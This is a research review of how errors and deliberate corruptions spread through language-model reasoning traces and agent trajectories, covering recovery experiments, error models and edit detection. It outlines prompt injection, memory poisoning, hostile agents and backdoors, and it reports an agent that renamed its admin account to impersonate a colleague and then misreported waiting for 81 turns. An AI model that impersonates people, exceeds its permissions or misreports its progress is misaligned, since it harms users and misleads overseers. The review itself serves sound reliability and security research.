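# How reasoning and agent trajectories are corrupted, and what their consistency can show

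## What is a trajectory, and how can one bad step matter?

A trajectory is the ordered record of a language model's attempt at a task: the reasoning it writes, the actions it takes, the results it gets back, and its final answer. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes new ones, so a wrong step near the start can affect everything after it, whether the model made the mistake or someone planted it. Some researchers study this by editing a model's reasoning partway through and observing what follows. Others attack agents through the documents they read and the tools they use. Others measure consistency, meaning how similar trajectories stay when a system repeats a task or when one step has changed.

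### Earlier text as evidence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the calculation runs again. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, write the same thing for whole steps of reasoning:

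$$s_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_t$ is step number $t$, and $\pi$ is the model. The model draws step $t$ at random, with probabilities that depend on the question and every earlier step. The formula has no term for whether those steps are correct. If the model gets a sum wrong at step 3, the wrong sum appears to the right of the bar at step 4, exactly as the correct one would have. A sum that an outsider had typed in would appear there too.

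Developers first train a model on existing text, where the preceding words are always the real ones, but a running model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and concern about it predates today's models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that every token after the first error is based on corrupted text, which shifts the model's predictions away from those that the correct text would have produced.

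A model does not have to build on its mistake. If it gets a sum wrong and the original figures are three lines above, the text contradicts itself, and a good model may well give high odds to a next sentence that points this out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi et al., 2026) argues that the usual training leaves this largely to chance. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of output that reached a correct answer more likely. Each attempt starts from a clean question, and the procedure never directly teaches a model when to distrust text already on the page. The self-checking that models learn is therefore mostly a by-product, and they often go along with a corrupted step.

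### Booking a meeting with Dave

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long trace before it answers. On a mathematics problem, the trace and the answer make up the whole trajectory. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls tools (programs such as an email search or a calendar), reads what they return, and chooses its next action. Its trajectory therefore also includes a lot of text that the model did not write, such as what the tools return.

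In one task from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), an agent has to find an email from Acme Corp, look up its sender, Dave, and schedule a one-hour meeting for 4 March at 3pm. The model receives some standing instructions and the request. It replies with a tool call, which is a tool's name and its arguments, such as "search emails" with the query "Acme". The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and calls the contact lookup, which returns an email address, a phone number and a company. It then calls the calendar with a title, date, time, duration and list of attendees, and finally writes a short summary for the user. This task needs three calls, and Yagubyan let the loop run for at most ten rounds.

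Real assistants often have agent memory, a store of records from earlier tasks that the agent retrieves in later ones, such as a note of Dave's address from the last time they met. They are often also multi-agent systems, in which one agent might read the mail, another search the contacts and a third run the calendar, passing messages or partial results between them. The agent that books the meeting then sees only what another agent wrote about the email.

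Now suppose the address book holds two Daves, and the model picks the wrong one at the second step. The calendar call that follows is correct given that choice, with the right date, time and format, but the invitation goes to a stranger. The closing summary reports that the meeting with Dave is booked, and the user has little reason to doubt it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) borrows three terms from the engineering of reliable computers to distinguish the stages of a mistake like this one. A fault is the candidate cause, here picking the wrong contact. An error is a deviation in the state of the system, here the wrong address in the agent's working text. A failure is a breach of what the task required, here the invitation sent to a stranger. An agent that notices the company field does not say Acme, and looks Dave up again, has had a fault and an error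 but no failure. Reaching the correct result despite a wrong step in the trajectory is called recovery.

Their definition of a trajectory includes the state of the outside world as well as the agent's actions and observations, because an error can change things outside the transcript, such as somebody's calendar. They retell a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The damage came partly from messaging the wrong person and partly from the agent's belief, which it never rechecked, that Alex had received the question. The account still had its new name when the run ended.

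### Where a bad step can enter

Bad steps probably come most often from the model itself. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Nearly all the runs came from two multi-agent systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, working on ordinary benchmark questions. In 40 runs, the origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, an agent claimed a fact, result or check that it had never obtained, and in 10 it misread or dropped information that was available to it. Together, these make up 79% of the failures, a wide margin. The figures need some caution because a language model, Anthropic's Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues had no human agreement rates to report. A sample of only failures also cannot show how often each kind of error occurs in runs that succeed.

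Tool results are the second source of errors. The email search may return last year's thread, or the contact lookup may return an address that Dave no longer uses. Faulty tools and interfaces started only 7 of the 95 failures, and the external environment started 1, but the tasks ran in sandboxes, which are arguably tidier than a real inbox.

A stored memory can carry an old mistake into a new task. If the agent saves the wrong Dave's address after the first meeting, it may retrieve that record before the second. By then, the search that produced the address is gone and only the address remains.

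Another agent's message can have a similar effect within a single task. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager agent gave its group a garbled or substituted version of the task. The agents doing the work never saw the real question, so they were answering a different one however well they reasoned.

Errors can also start earlier than all of these, in the training data. A model may have learned a false fact or a bad habit during training, and the first bad step then looks like any other step within the trajectory. Training can also leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

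### Accident and attack

Both accidents and attackers can introduce errors through each of these routes. The wrong address looks the same in the trajectory either way, but an attacker chooses the error. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, stresses that a hostile agent is a different kind of problem from an unreliable one, since it can give different peers different stories, hide its behaviour from a supervisor and coordinate with accomplices. Asking three agents and taking the majority answer is therefore a sensible precaution when their mistakes are scattered, but a much weaker one when someone has arranged for two of them to make the same mistake.

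Unlike accidents, attacks also require access. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, sorts access into three levels: the inputs that anyone can reach, the agent's internal state (such as retrieved memories and tool outputs), and the system-level instructions that govern it. Access to the inputs is often enough to affect the internal state, because the agent itself brings outside text into it. The attacker in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) can only put content into web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs that the agent will read as it works. The attacker cannot read or edit the agent's memory, alter its instructions, pose as the user or see its reasoning. The agent saves the planted text to memory and retrieves it in a later session with no further help from the attacker. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the attacker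 is an ordinary user who sends ordinary queries, and the victim is another user of the same agent.

The table below compares accidents and attacks for each route in the meeting example. The access column's entries for tools, memory and other agents largely follow *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that use tools.

| Where the step enters | Accident | Attack | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
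| The model's own reasoning | The model picks the wrong Dave | Someone writes a false step into the trace | Control of the text that the model continues from, which is easiest with an open-weight model |
| Tool result | The search returns an outdated email | An email or web page contains text meant to steer the agent | The ability to send or publish something the agent will read |
| Stored memory | A saved address has gone out of date | The agent stores a planted record and retrieves it later | Ordinary use of a shared agent, or content the agent will read |
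| Another agent's message | The mail-reading agent garbles the name | A hostile agent joins, or someone forges a message | Permission to register an agent, or a way into the message channel |
| Training data | The model learned something false | Someone plants a backdoor | A way to add training data or alter the model's weights |

The routes also differ in how long an attack can go without taking effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by whether they take effect within one call to the model, within one session, across sessions, or through something in the weights that stays inactive until triggered. For the slower kinds, a user who inspects the failed trajectory may find only one plausible line from memory, because the intrusion happened weeks earlier. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies with public code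 or data. Most of that work concerns prompts, memory and tools in single agents, and less of it covers attacks on complex multi-agent systems or very long tasks.

### A two-state model of error and recovery

The simplest way to estimate how bad steps affect a long trajectory is to multiply together the probabilities that each step is correct. If each step goes wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others, then 100 steps are all correct with probability $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. The probability falls below one half at step 69. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces a well-known version of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to single tokens and concluded that models that write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a similar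 curve fitted agents' results on software and research tasks reasonably well. He took the fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The multiplication treats every error as permanent. To relax this, let the trajectory be in one of two states at each step, on the right path or in error. Call the chance of slipping into error $q$ and the chance of getting back $r$. If $c_t$ is the probability of being on the right path after step $t$, then

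$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,(1-c_t)$$

The first term is the share of trajectories that were right and stayed right, and the second is the share that were in error and returned. Over many steps $c_t$ approaches $r/(q+r)$, the value at which trajectories enter and leave error at the same rate. With $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.10$, the long-run share of correct states is 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91. The average stretch on the right path lasts 100 steps and the average stretch in error lasts 10, so a trajectory is on the right path for an average of 100 steps in every 110.

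The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 0.366, because recovering from an error does not erase it. Recovery raises the chance of being right at step 100 to 0.91, and for most tasks that is the chance that matters.

In this model, recovery matters as much as the error rate on long tasks, because the long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Either halving the error rate to 0.005 or doubling the recovery rate to 0.20 raises the share to 0.95. Recovery makes little difference on short tasks, because there is almost no time to recover from an error. After the three tool calls of the meeting task, the chance of being on the right path is 0.973 with recovery and 0.970 without.

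These rates are made up for illustration, and the model makes strong assumptions. It treats $q$ and $r$ as constant, and it assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, regardless of how long an error has been there or what now depends on it. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) derive the same long-run formula for a small open-weight language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, that repeatedly checks and rewrites whole solutions. They also have to assume that the language model's ability to improve stays the same from round to round. *MarkovScale* (2026) applies two states to successive answers and presents them as a deliberate simplification. Gan and colleagues drop the constant rates and estimate a separate "break" and "repair" probability for each step from its text.

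Error rates could plausibly rise or fall as a trajectory gets longer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which past errors make new ones more likely, so that the chance of failure at step $t$ is roughly $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the failure rate on clean text and $c$ is the strength of the effect. Nobody has fitted these parameters to data, but with $\bar{q} = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$ the risk per step would reach about 0.07 by step 100. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the rate falls for tokens, because only 5% to 10% of them depend on distant context and the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. If only 9 tokens in 100 could go wrong, each with a 1% risk, all 100 would be correct with probability 0.91 even without recovery. For agents, Ord has since withdrawn the assumption of a constant rate in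 *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

The two-state model also assumes that the agent can undo every error, which is untrue once it acts on the world. Wang and colleagues add a third state, irreversible failure, which a trajectory in error enters with some probability at each step and never leaves. In the meeting example, this could happen when the wrong Dave opens a confidential attachment. Given enough steps, every trajectory now fails irreversibly, but recovery can delay this considerably. If each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and a 5% chance of making an existing error irreversible, raising the recovery rate from 0 to 25% increases the share of trajectories that avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

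## Do models recover from a wrong step in their reasoning?

The recovery rate in the two-state model was invented, but researchers can measure something like it by inserting errors into a language model's reasoning and counting how often the model still reaches the right answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, recovered about 98% of the time in one experiment and 21% in another.

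### Cutting and altering a trace

The experiment starts with a problem that the model has already solved. The researcher keeps the trace that led to the right answer only up to a chosen point. The researcher then makes an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the trajectory, such as replacing the last remaining step or adding a wrong one after it. The model continues from the altered text as though it had written all of it. Researchers call this prefilling, and it usually requires an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Because a single continuation could be right or wrong by chance, the researcher samples several and counts the correct answers.

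Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open-weight models. They treated each paragraph of a trace as a step and measured position by length. If the steps are $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and $|R_j|$ is the number of characters in step $j$, then step $i$ sits at

$$t_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i} |R_j|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |R_j|}$$

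They cut each trace at the steps nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length and sampled eight continuations from each altered trace.

One of their problems asks for a two-digit number $N$. Writing a 5 in front of it gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times $N$, so $500 + N = 9N - 12$ and $N = 64$. They inserted a false rule partway through a trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, stating that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. A model that relied on this rule would write $9N = 490 + N$ and get 61.25, which isn't a whole number. In the continuation they print, the model rejects the rule in its next sentence and goes back to the wording of the problem.

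The study's main measure, majority robustness, counts a problem as a success if at least five of the eight continuations are correct. If six end in 64 and two do not, the problem passes. A model's score is the share of problems that pass. Majority voting reduces the effect of chance, but it also hides some failures. If each continuation independently has a 75% chance of being correct, the problem passes 89% of the time, and with a 90% chance it passes 99.5% of the time.

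A model can reach the right answer without correcting the wrong step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations by what happens to the altered step. In one example, the trace is about which part of a cell produces energy, and the altered step confidently names the Golgi apparatus instead of the mitochondria. The model may correct the claim, follow it to the wrong answer, or continue about mitochondria as if the claim were not there. Correcting the step and bypassing it both count as recovery here, although bypassing it also raises the question of whether the model was using its trace at all. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give a correct final answer even when the trace stays corrupted.

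### One bad step

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine models. Five were R1-Distill models, ranging from 1.5 billion (1.5B) to 32B parameters, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on traces from its R1 model. The others were Llama-Nemotron-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, to separate the effect of the intervention from ordinary failure: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. Applying seven interventions at five positions produced about 2.9 million continuations.

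The table gives mean robustness scores on the mathematics problems for a cut 10% of the way through the trace. The last column gives the change in trace length, excluding the inserted text and averaged over all five positions. The medians are across the nine models.

| Intervention | Median score | Lowest score | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | 98.8% | 85.1% (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | +6% |
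| Paraphrase the whole trace so far | 83.2% | 77.9% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | −37% |
| Scatter random characters through the last step | 94.1% | 80.2% (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | +18% |
| Replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | 93.2% | 73.0% (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | +158% |
| Add a wrong step | 97.5% | 81.6% (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | +16% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | 98.6% | 82.9% (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | +20% |
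| Replace the last step with a sentence that starts reasoning about another topic | 91.8% | 48.7% (EXAONE-Deep-32B) | +35% |

Most of these scores are close to the maximum, and a wrong step lowers them even less than it appears to. Adding a correct step is the closest thing to a control, because it interrupts the trace without making it wrong. The smallest model scored 85.1% after a correct step and 81.6% after a wrong one, so most of its failures would probably have happened without the mistake, since a model that solved a problem once will not necessarily solve it again.

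Interventions generally did less harm later in the trace, when the model had already written more correct work. After a wrong step, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 81.6% at the 10% cut and 93.3% at the 90% cut. But when a paragraph of Wikipedia was inserted, QwQ-32B did worse at later cuts, falling from 84.7% at the earliest to 76.5% at the latest. EXAONE-Deep-32B almost never failed after a false mathematical step, but a single sentence about an unrelated topic halved its score. Results on the science and logic problems were broadly similar.

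Strong models also recovered from repeated mistakes. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% with one wrong step to 99.1% with five. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5B model from 63.4% to 45.6%.

They then had one model continue an altered trace that another had begun. Majority robustness was 97.1% when QwQ-32B continued the 1.5B model's traces, against 99.3% when it continued its own. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 67.1% on QwQ-32B's traces and 65.3% on its own. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the trace than on the quality of the earlier reasoning.

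The makers of closed models do not allow this kind of editing, but an outsider can still put a flawed partial solution in the prompt and ask the model to finish it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) did this with 13 models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took the first few steps of worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and altered them in five ways, with 100 problems for each.

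Arithmetic mistakes lowered accuracy the most, by 18 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while GPT 5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the mistake than without it, which is noise on 100 problems. In one problem, the supplied working gave the sum of 42 and 14 buttons as 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and got the wrong answer. In another, the working gave 40 minus 7 as 89, and Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used 33.

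The other alterations had smaller effects. Changing the units partway through lowered scores by 9 points, partly because of how answers were marked. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was marked wrong for answering 9,600 seconds when the expected answer was 160 minutes, which is the same length of time. A false claim attributed to the problem's author lowered scores by 3 points, missing steps by 2, and irrelevant extra steps by less than half a point.

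### Doubt and its price

Continuations that recover often begin with something like "Wait, no". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an intervention expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' (Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share jumped after interventions that added noise or errors, rose less after a correct step from another model, and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in continuations that ended in the right answer.

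Paraphrasing, by contrast, made the models express less doubt. The paraphrased text kept the content but lost most of the doubt, which appeared in only 7% of its sentences, and the models then expressed doubt in only 8% of their own. Paraphrasing also lowered scores more consistently than any other intervention. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is an important way for models to recover, and that removing these expressions makes models stop too early.

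The evidence for the second half of this claim is mixed. Paraphrasing shortened QwQ-32B's traces by 44% and EXAONE-Deep-32B's by 22%, yet both models still scored 99% or more. Scores fell in the R1-Distill models and Llama-Nemotron-8B. Paraphrasing also changes a lot besides the hesitation. GPT-5.1 judged 7 of 100 mathematics paraphrases not equivalent to the original, although this is too few to explain R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's 18-point drop. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations could distinguish paraphrased reasoning from the original with up to 99.6% accuracy, so the models represent the two differently, whatever the reason.

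Adding the word "Wait" after an intervention is a more direct test, since it changes almost nothing else. On the logic problems, it raised majority robustness by 20.5 points after an early unrelated sentence, but by only 3 points after an early paraphrase and by about 1 point or less after a wrong step or a false fact at any position. The models had little room to improve in the last two cases, but the small gain after a paraphrase suggests that a lack of doubt is only part of the problem. EXAONE-Deep-32B gained the most, and QwQ-32B gained almost nothing.

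Models can also recheck their work without noticing that they are answering the wrong question. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the opening of a trace about one question at the start of a model's reasoning about another. In 29 of the 30 failures they read from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the model stopped at least once to reconsider, but checked its work on the wrong question. When they added "But wait, let me think again" to various kinds of unhelpful text, accuracy rose by 2 to 34 points. The gains were largest after complete wrong solutions and complete solutions to a slightly different question, but even then accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to watch for mistakes made almost no difference.

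Models without reasoning training seem to have a similar problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) covers 27,568 altered continuations from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Inserting statements of low confidence, written as percentages, steered the models away from wrong paths. But the models rarely produced such statements at the right moment themselves, and even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

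Recovery also uses extra tokens. After a wrong step, the median model in von Recum and colleagues' experiment wrote a trace 16% longer than the original. After a paragraph of Wikipedia, the median increase was 158%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote more than seven times its original length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus can skew averages across models, because it wrote about five times as much after almost any intervention, including a correct step. It was probably reacting to the interruption or starting again, rather than responding to the error. In the other models, irrelevant text lengthened the trace much more than a false statement about the problem did.

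### Long detours

A wrong turn can easily run to many paragraphs before anything stops it. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested something closer to this with 15 open-weight models of 1.5B to 32B. Their recoverability test takes a question the model can solve and cuts its trace. It then adds a short transition ("Wait. Let me think") and the first fifth of a trace that the same model wrote for a different question. They write the model's task as

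$$(r^{\text{off}}, a^{\text{off}}) \sim M(\cdot \mid q, [r^{\text{og}}, r^{\text{steer}}])$$

where $q$ is the question, $r^{\text{og}}$ is the model's original reasoning up to the cut, and $r^{\text{steer}}$ is the distracting text. The model $M$ has to produce the rest of the reasoning and an answer. If it just continues the distraction, it solves the wrong question.

On 200 mathematics questions that every model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, the average recovery rate was 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B, the best model on the ordinary mathematics benchmarks, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest, recovered 98.4% of the time. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and recovery works out at about −0.2, which is too weak to mean much with so few models, but a high benchmark score clearly did not guarantee recovery. The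 average is 81.5% without the two models that recovered least often, AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B (29.3%). On coding questions, average recovery was 59.1%.

Yang and colleagues placed their text at the very start of the reasoning, so the model had nothing of its own to go back to. They used five R1-Distill models of 7B to 70B on 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding, with four kinds of unhelpful text:

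- rambling with no information about the question;
- reasoning about an unrelated question;
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- a wrong solution to the right question, taken from a weaker model.

All four lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original level. When asked directly, the models could usually identify irrelevant text, and the larger ones did so almost perfectly, but this did not stop them from continuing it. In 28 of the 30 failures that the researchers read, R1-Distill-Llama-70B continued the inserted line of thought. In the 30 successes, it identified the mismatch during its reasoning 16 times, returned to the real question only in its final response 9 times, and guessed correctly 5 times.

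Larger models did worse on short irrelevant openings, which were only the first 10% of another trace. The smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep.

A model that never followed unfamiliar reasoning would do well on all these tests, but it could not use good advice either. Li and Goyal therefore added a guidability test. They chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a correct trace from a stronger model. None of the ten models solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were hard for all of them. Each model solved 20% to 35% of its own set of hard problems, but the supplied text already contained the answer in nearly a fifth of cases. Some models rejected that answer and went on to a wrong one.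 When the models received similar help on problems they could already solve, they got at least 98% right, so unfamiliar wording was probably not the obstacle. Seven of the same models did better on hard coding problems, solving up to 47.3%, though much of their success came from text that already gave them what they needed.

### How training changes recovery

The 15 models differ in too many ways to show why some are fragile, so Li and Goyal trained their own. They taught Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters to imitate traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, a process called distillation. All the traces ended in correct answers. The students had similar scores on ordinary mathematics, but at all three sizes, those that learned from AM-Thinking-32B were significantly worse at recovering. Whatever makes AM-Thinking-32B fragile must be present in its correct solutions, perhaps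 in how it writes or how rarely it backtracks, so a developer who checked only the answers would miss it.

Li and Goyal then trained the two smaller AM-Thinking students further with reinforcement learning. Recoverability rose by 15 to 29 points and ordinary mathematics scores by 5 to 8, and the students caught up with those that had learned from the other two teachers. The training did not target recovery, so this improvement was a by-product. Li and Goyal suggest, but did not test, that it arose because imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failures. The result also comes from small students of one fragile teacher, and AM-Thinking-32B had itself been through reinforcement learning.

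LIMO-32B's training on only 817 carefully selected examples raised a different suspicion, that small training sets make models fragile. Li and Goyal trained 3B models on two small sets of this kind (600 and about 800 examples) and on two sets of more than 8,000. The small sets made recovery erratic but did not always produce fragile models. Two versions saved at different points in the same training run could have similar mathematics scores but very different recovery rates.

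### Why the results differ

The studies by von Recum and colleagues and by Li and Goyal have five models in common, so the choice of models cannot fully explain their disagreement. The table compares their most similar interventions, which are a single sentence about another topic and the first fifth of a trace about another question. All the problems are in mathematics.

| Model | One sentence at 10% (von Recum and colleagues) | One sentence at 50% | Long distraction at the start (Li and Goyal) | Long distraction at 20% | Long distraction at 60% |
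|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.5% | 84.4% | 44.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.9% | 98.1% | 48.5% | 77.0% | 82.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.5% | 97.1% | 65.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.1% | 98.5% | 21.0% | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.6% | 89.0% | 53.0% | 79.5% | 88.5% |

Where the trace was cut explains much of the gap. The two studies nearly agree about QwQ-32B in the middle of a trace. They differ most at the very start, although von Recum and colleagues' earliest cut came after the first tenth of the trace. Average recovery across Li and Goyal's 15 models was 56% at the start, 77% at the 20% cut and 81% at the 80% cut. Yang and colleagues tested only the start, which helps explain why they found such poor recovery.

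Li and Goyal suspected that the opening matters because models tend to restate the question there. When they kept the first paragraph of the original trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's recovery at the start rose from 21.0% to 74.5%, and AM-Thinking-32B's from 16.5% to 55.0%. This is good evidence that a few lines of the right reasoning help a model recover. The restatement may not be the whole reason, because the same change lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's recovery from 95.5% to 66.0% at the 80% cut, which the hypothesis does not predict.

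Length is a plausible explanation, but none of the four studies isolated the effect of going from one sentence to a fifth of a trace. Li and Goyal doubled the distraction from 20% to 40% of a trace, using a separate set of problems for each model. Averaged over the four positions that both tests cover, recovery fell only from about 51% to 47%. We can infer little from this about the much larger increase from one sentence to 20%. Yang and colleagues compared lengths from 10% to 100%, but their full-length text also included a finished answer, so a model could fail just by accepting that answer. Models can also fail without a long insertion, as EXAONE-Deep-32B did after a single sentence.

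Which model wrote the distracting text seems to matter very little. Average recovery was 74.9% when Li and Goyal took the distractions from the model under test and 74.4% when they took them from other models. Their transition phrase might matter more, because it makes the change of subject look like a deliberate correction, but they did not test leaving it out. None of the studies put the same error in both a model's own trace and a solution supplied in the prompt. The idea that models rely on one more than the other is therefore a guess, and Aravindan and Kejriwal's figures are hard to compare with the rest.

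The choice of problems has a large effect, but it does not explain the gap in the table. Both studies used math problems that even a 1.5B model could solve, and Li and Goyal's requirement of eight correct answers out of eight was probably the stricter. When Li and Goyal chose questions separately for each model, including some that it solved only occasionally, average recovery fell from 74.9% to 53.8%. QwQ-32B recovered on 69.4% of the questions it solved most reliably and 35.0% of those it solved once in eight attempts. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that gets back to a hard question may still fail to answer it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that difficulty also changes how much the written steps matter. If so, a model could find it easier to bypass an error on an easy problem.

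Majority voting may inflate the scores of the models von Recum and colleagues tested, but it is not the main reason the scores are high. Without voting, they report that accuracy on the logic problems after a wrong step was 98.9% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 99.8% for QwQ-32B.

The studies also disagree about the effect of model size, which may depend on the kind of error. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimated that a model ten times larger keeps about 19 percentage points more of its normal accuracy after an arithmetic mistake, but less than one point more after irrelevant extra steps. They had to guess the sizes of the closed models. Von Recum and colleagues also found that their smallest model did worst after false steps. One possible explanation is that larger models tend to know enough mathematics to notice a false step, whereas leaving an irrelevant line of thought mostly requires returning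 to the question, which even a model that is excellent at mathematics may not have learned to do. This fits all four studies, but none of them tested it directly. If it is right, no single recovery rate describes a model. At the same early point in the same mathematics problems, EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered from a false step 99% of the time and from an unrelated sentence 49% of the time.

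## Do models notice altered reasoning, and can they be trained to repair it?

A model can reach the right answer from an altered trace without noticing the alteration. If someone changes a sum in line 12, the model might flag an error, locate it, or work around it and finish correctly. These are separate abilities, and the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found measure only the last one.

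### Noticing and locating an edit

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can notice and locate changes to their reasoning. It covers four large open-weight models available by May 2026: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. For each model, the researchers altered a random half of its reasoning traces, prefilled the model with one of the traces, and asked whether anyone had modified it. The instructions warned that someone with access to the trace might have changed it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The original questions came from graduate-level science, a broad mix of academic subjects, and a mathematics competition.

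The study used six kinds of edit:

- inserting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest;
- deleting one step;
- deleting the second half of the trace;
- paraphrasing one step;
- paraphrasing all the reasoning supplied;
- replacing the trace with another model's trace for the same problem.

Detection scores were generally only modestly above 50%, and often the difference was not significant. Even when half the trace was missing, most results on the science and academic questions were no better than chance. The rainforest sentence was the easiest edit to detect. Without the warning, scores stayed at chance, and the models did not comment on missing halves or substituted traces.

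Napa and colleagues also supplied only the first half of a trace and asked the model to point out any changes as it continued. Accuracy was similar or lower. When they replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was on topic but did not follow from the reasoning, accuracy fell below 50% for every model. Always answering "no" would score about 50%, so these models either flagged more intact traces than altered ones, or sometimes failed to give a verdict in the required format.

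On the academic questions, none of the four models did significantly better with its own reasoning traces than with another model's, and GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the other model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were spotting oddities in the reasoning and had no special knowledge of how they write.

To test whether models could locate a change, they altered every trace, told the model the kind of change, and asked where it was. On the academic questions, the models' accuracy at finding the rainforest sentence ranged from 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen3-235B). For a deleted or paraphrased step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits. Among some impressive exceptions, Kimi K2.5 found one deletion because the trace went through answer options A to G and then skipped to I.

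However, none of the six edits was designed to make the reasoning false. A paraphrase leaves nothing to correct, so a model that ignores one has arguably done nothing wrong. The study is therefore better evidence of whether models notice interference than of whether they notice mistakes. An earlier informal study by Cywiński and colleagues, posted in November 2025, suggests that this difference matters. According to Napa and colleagues' summary, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

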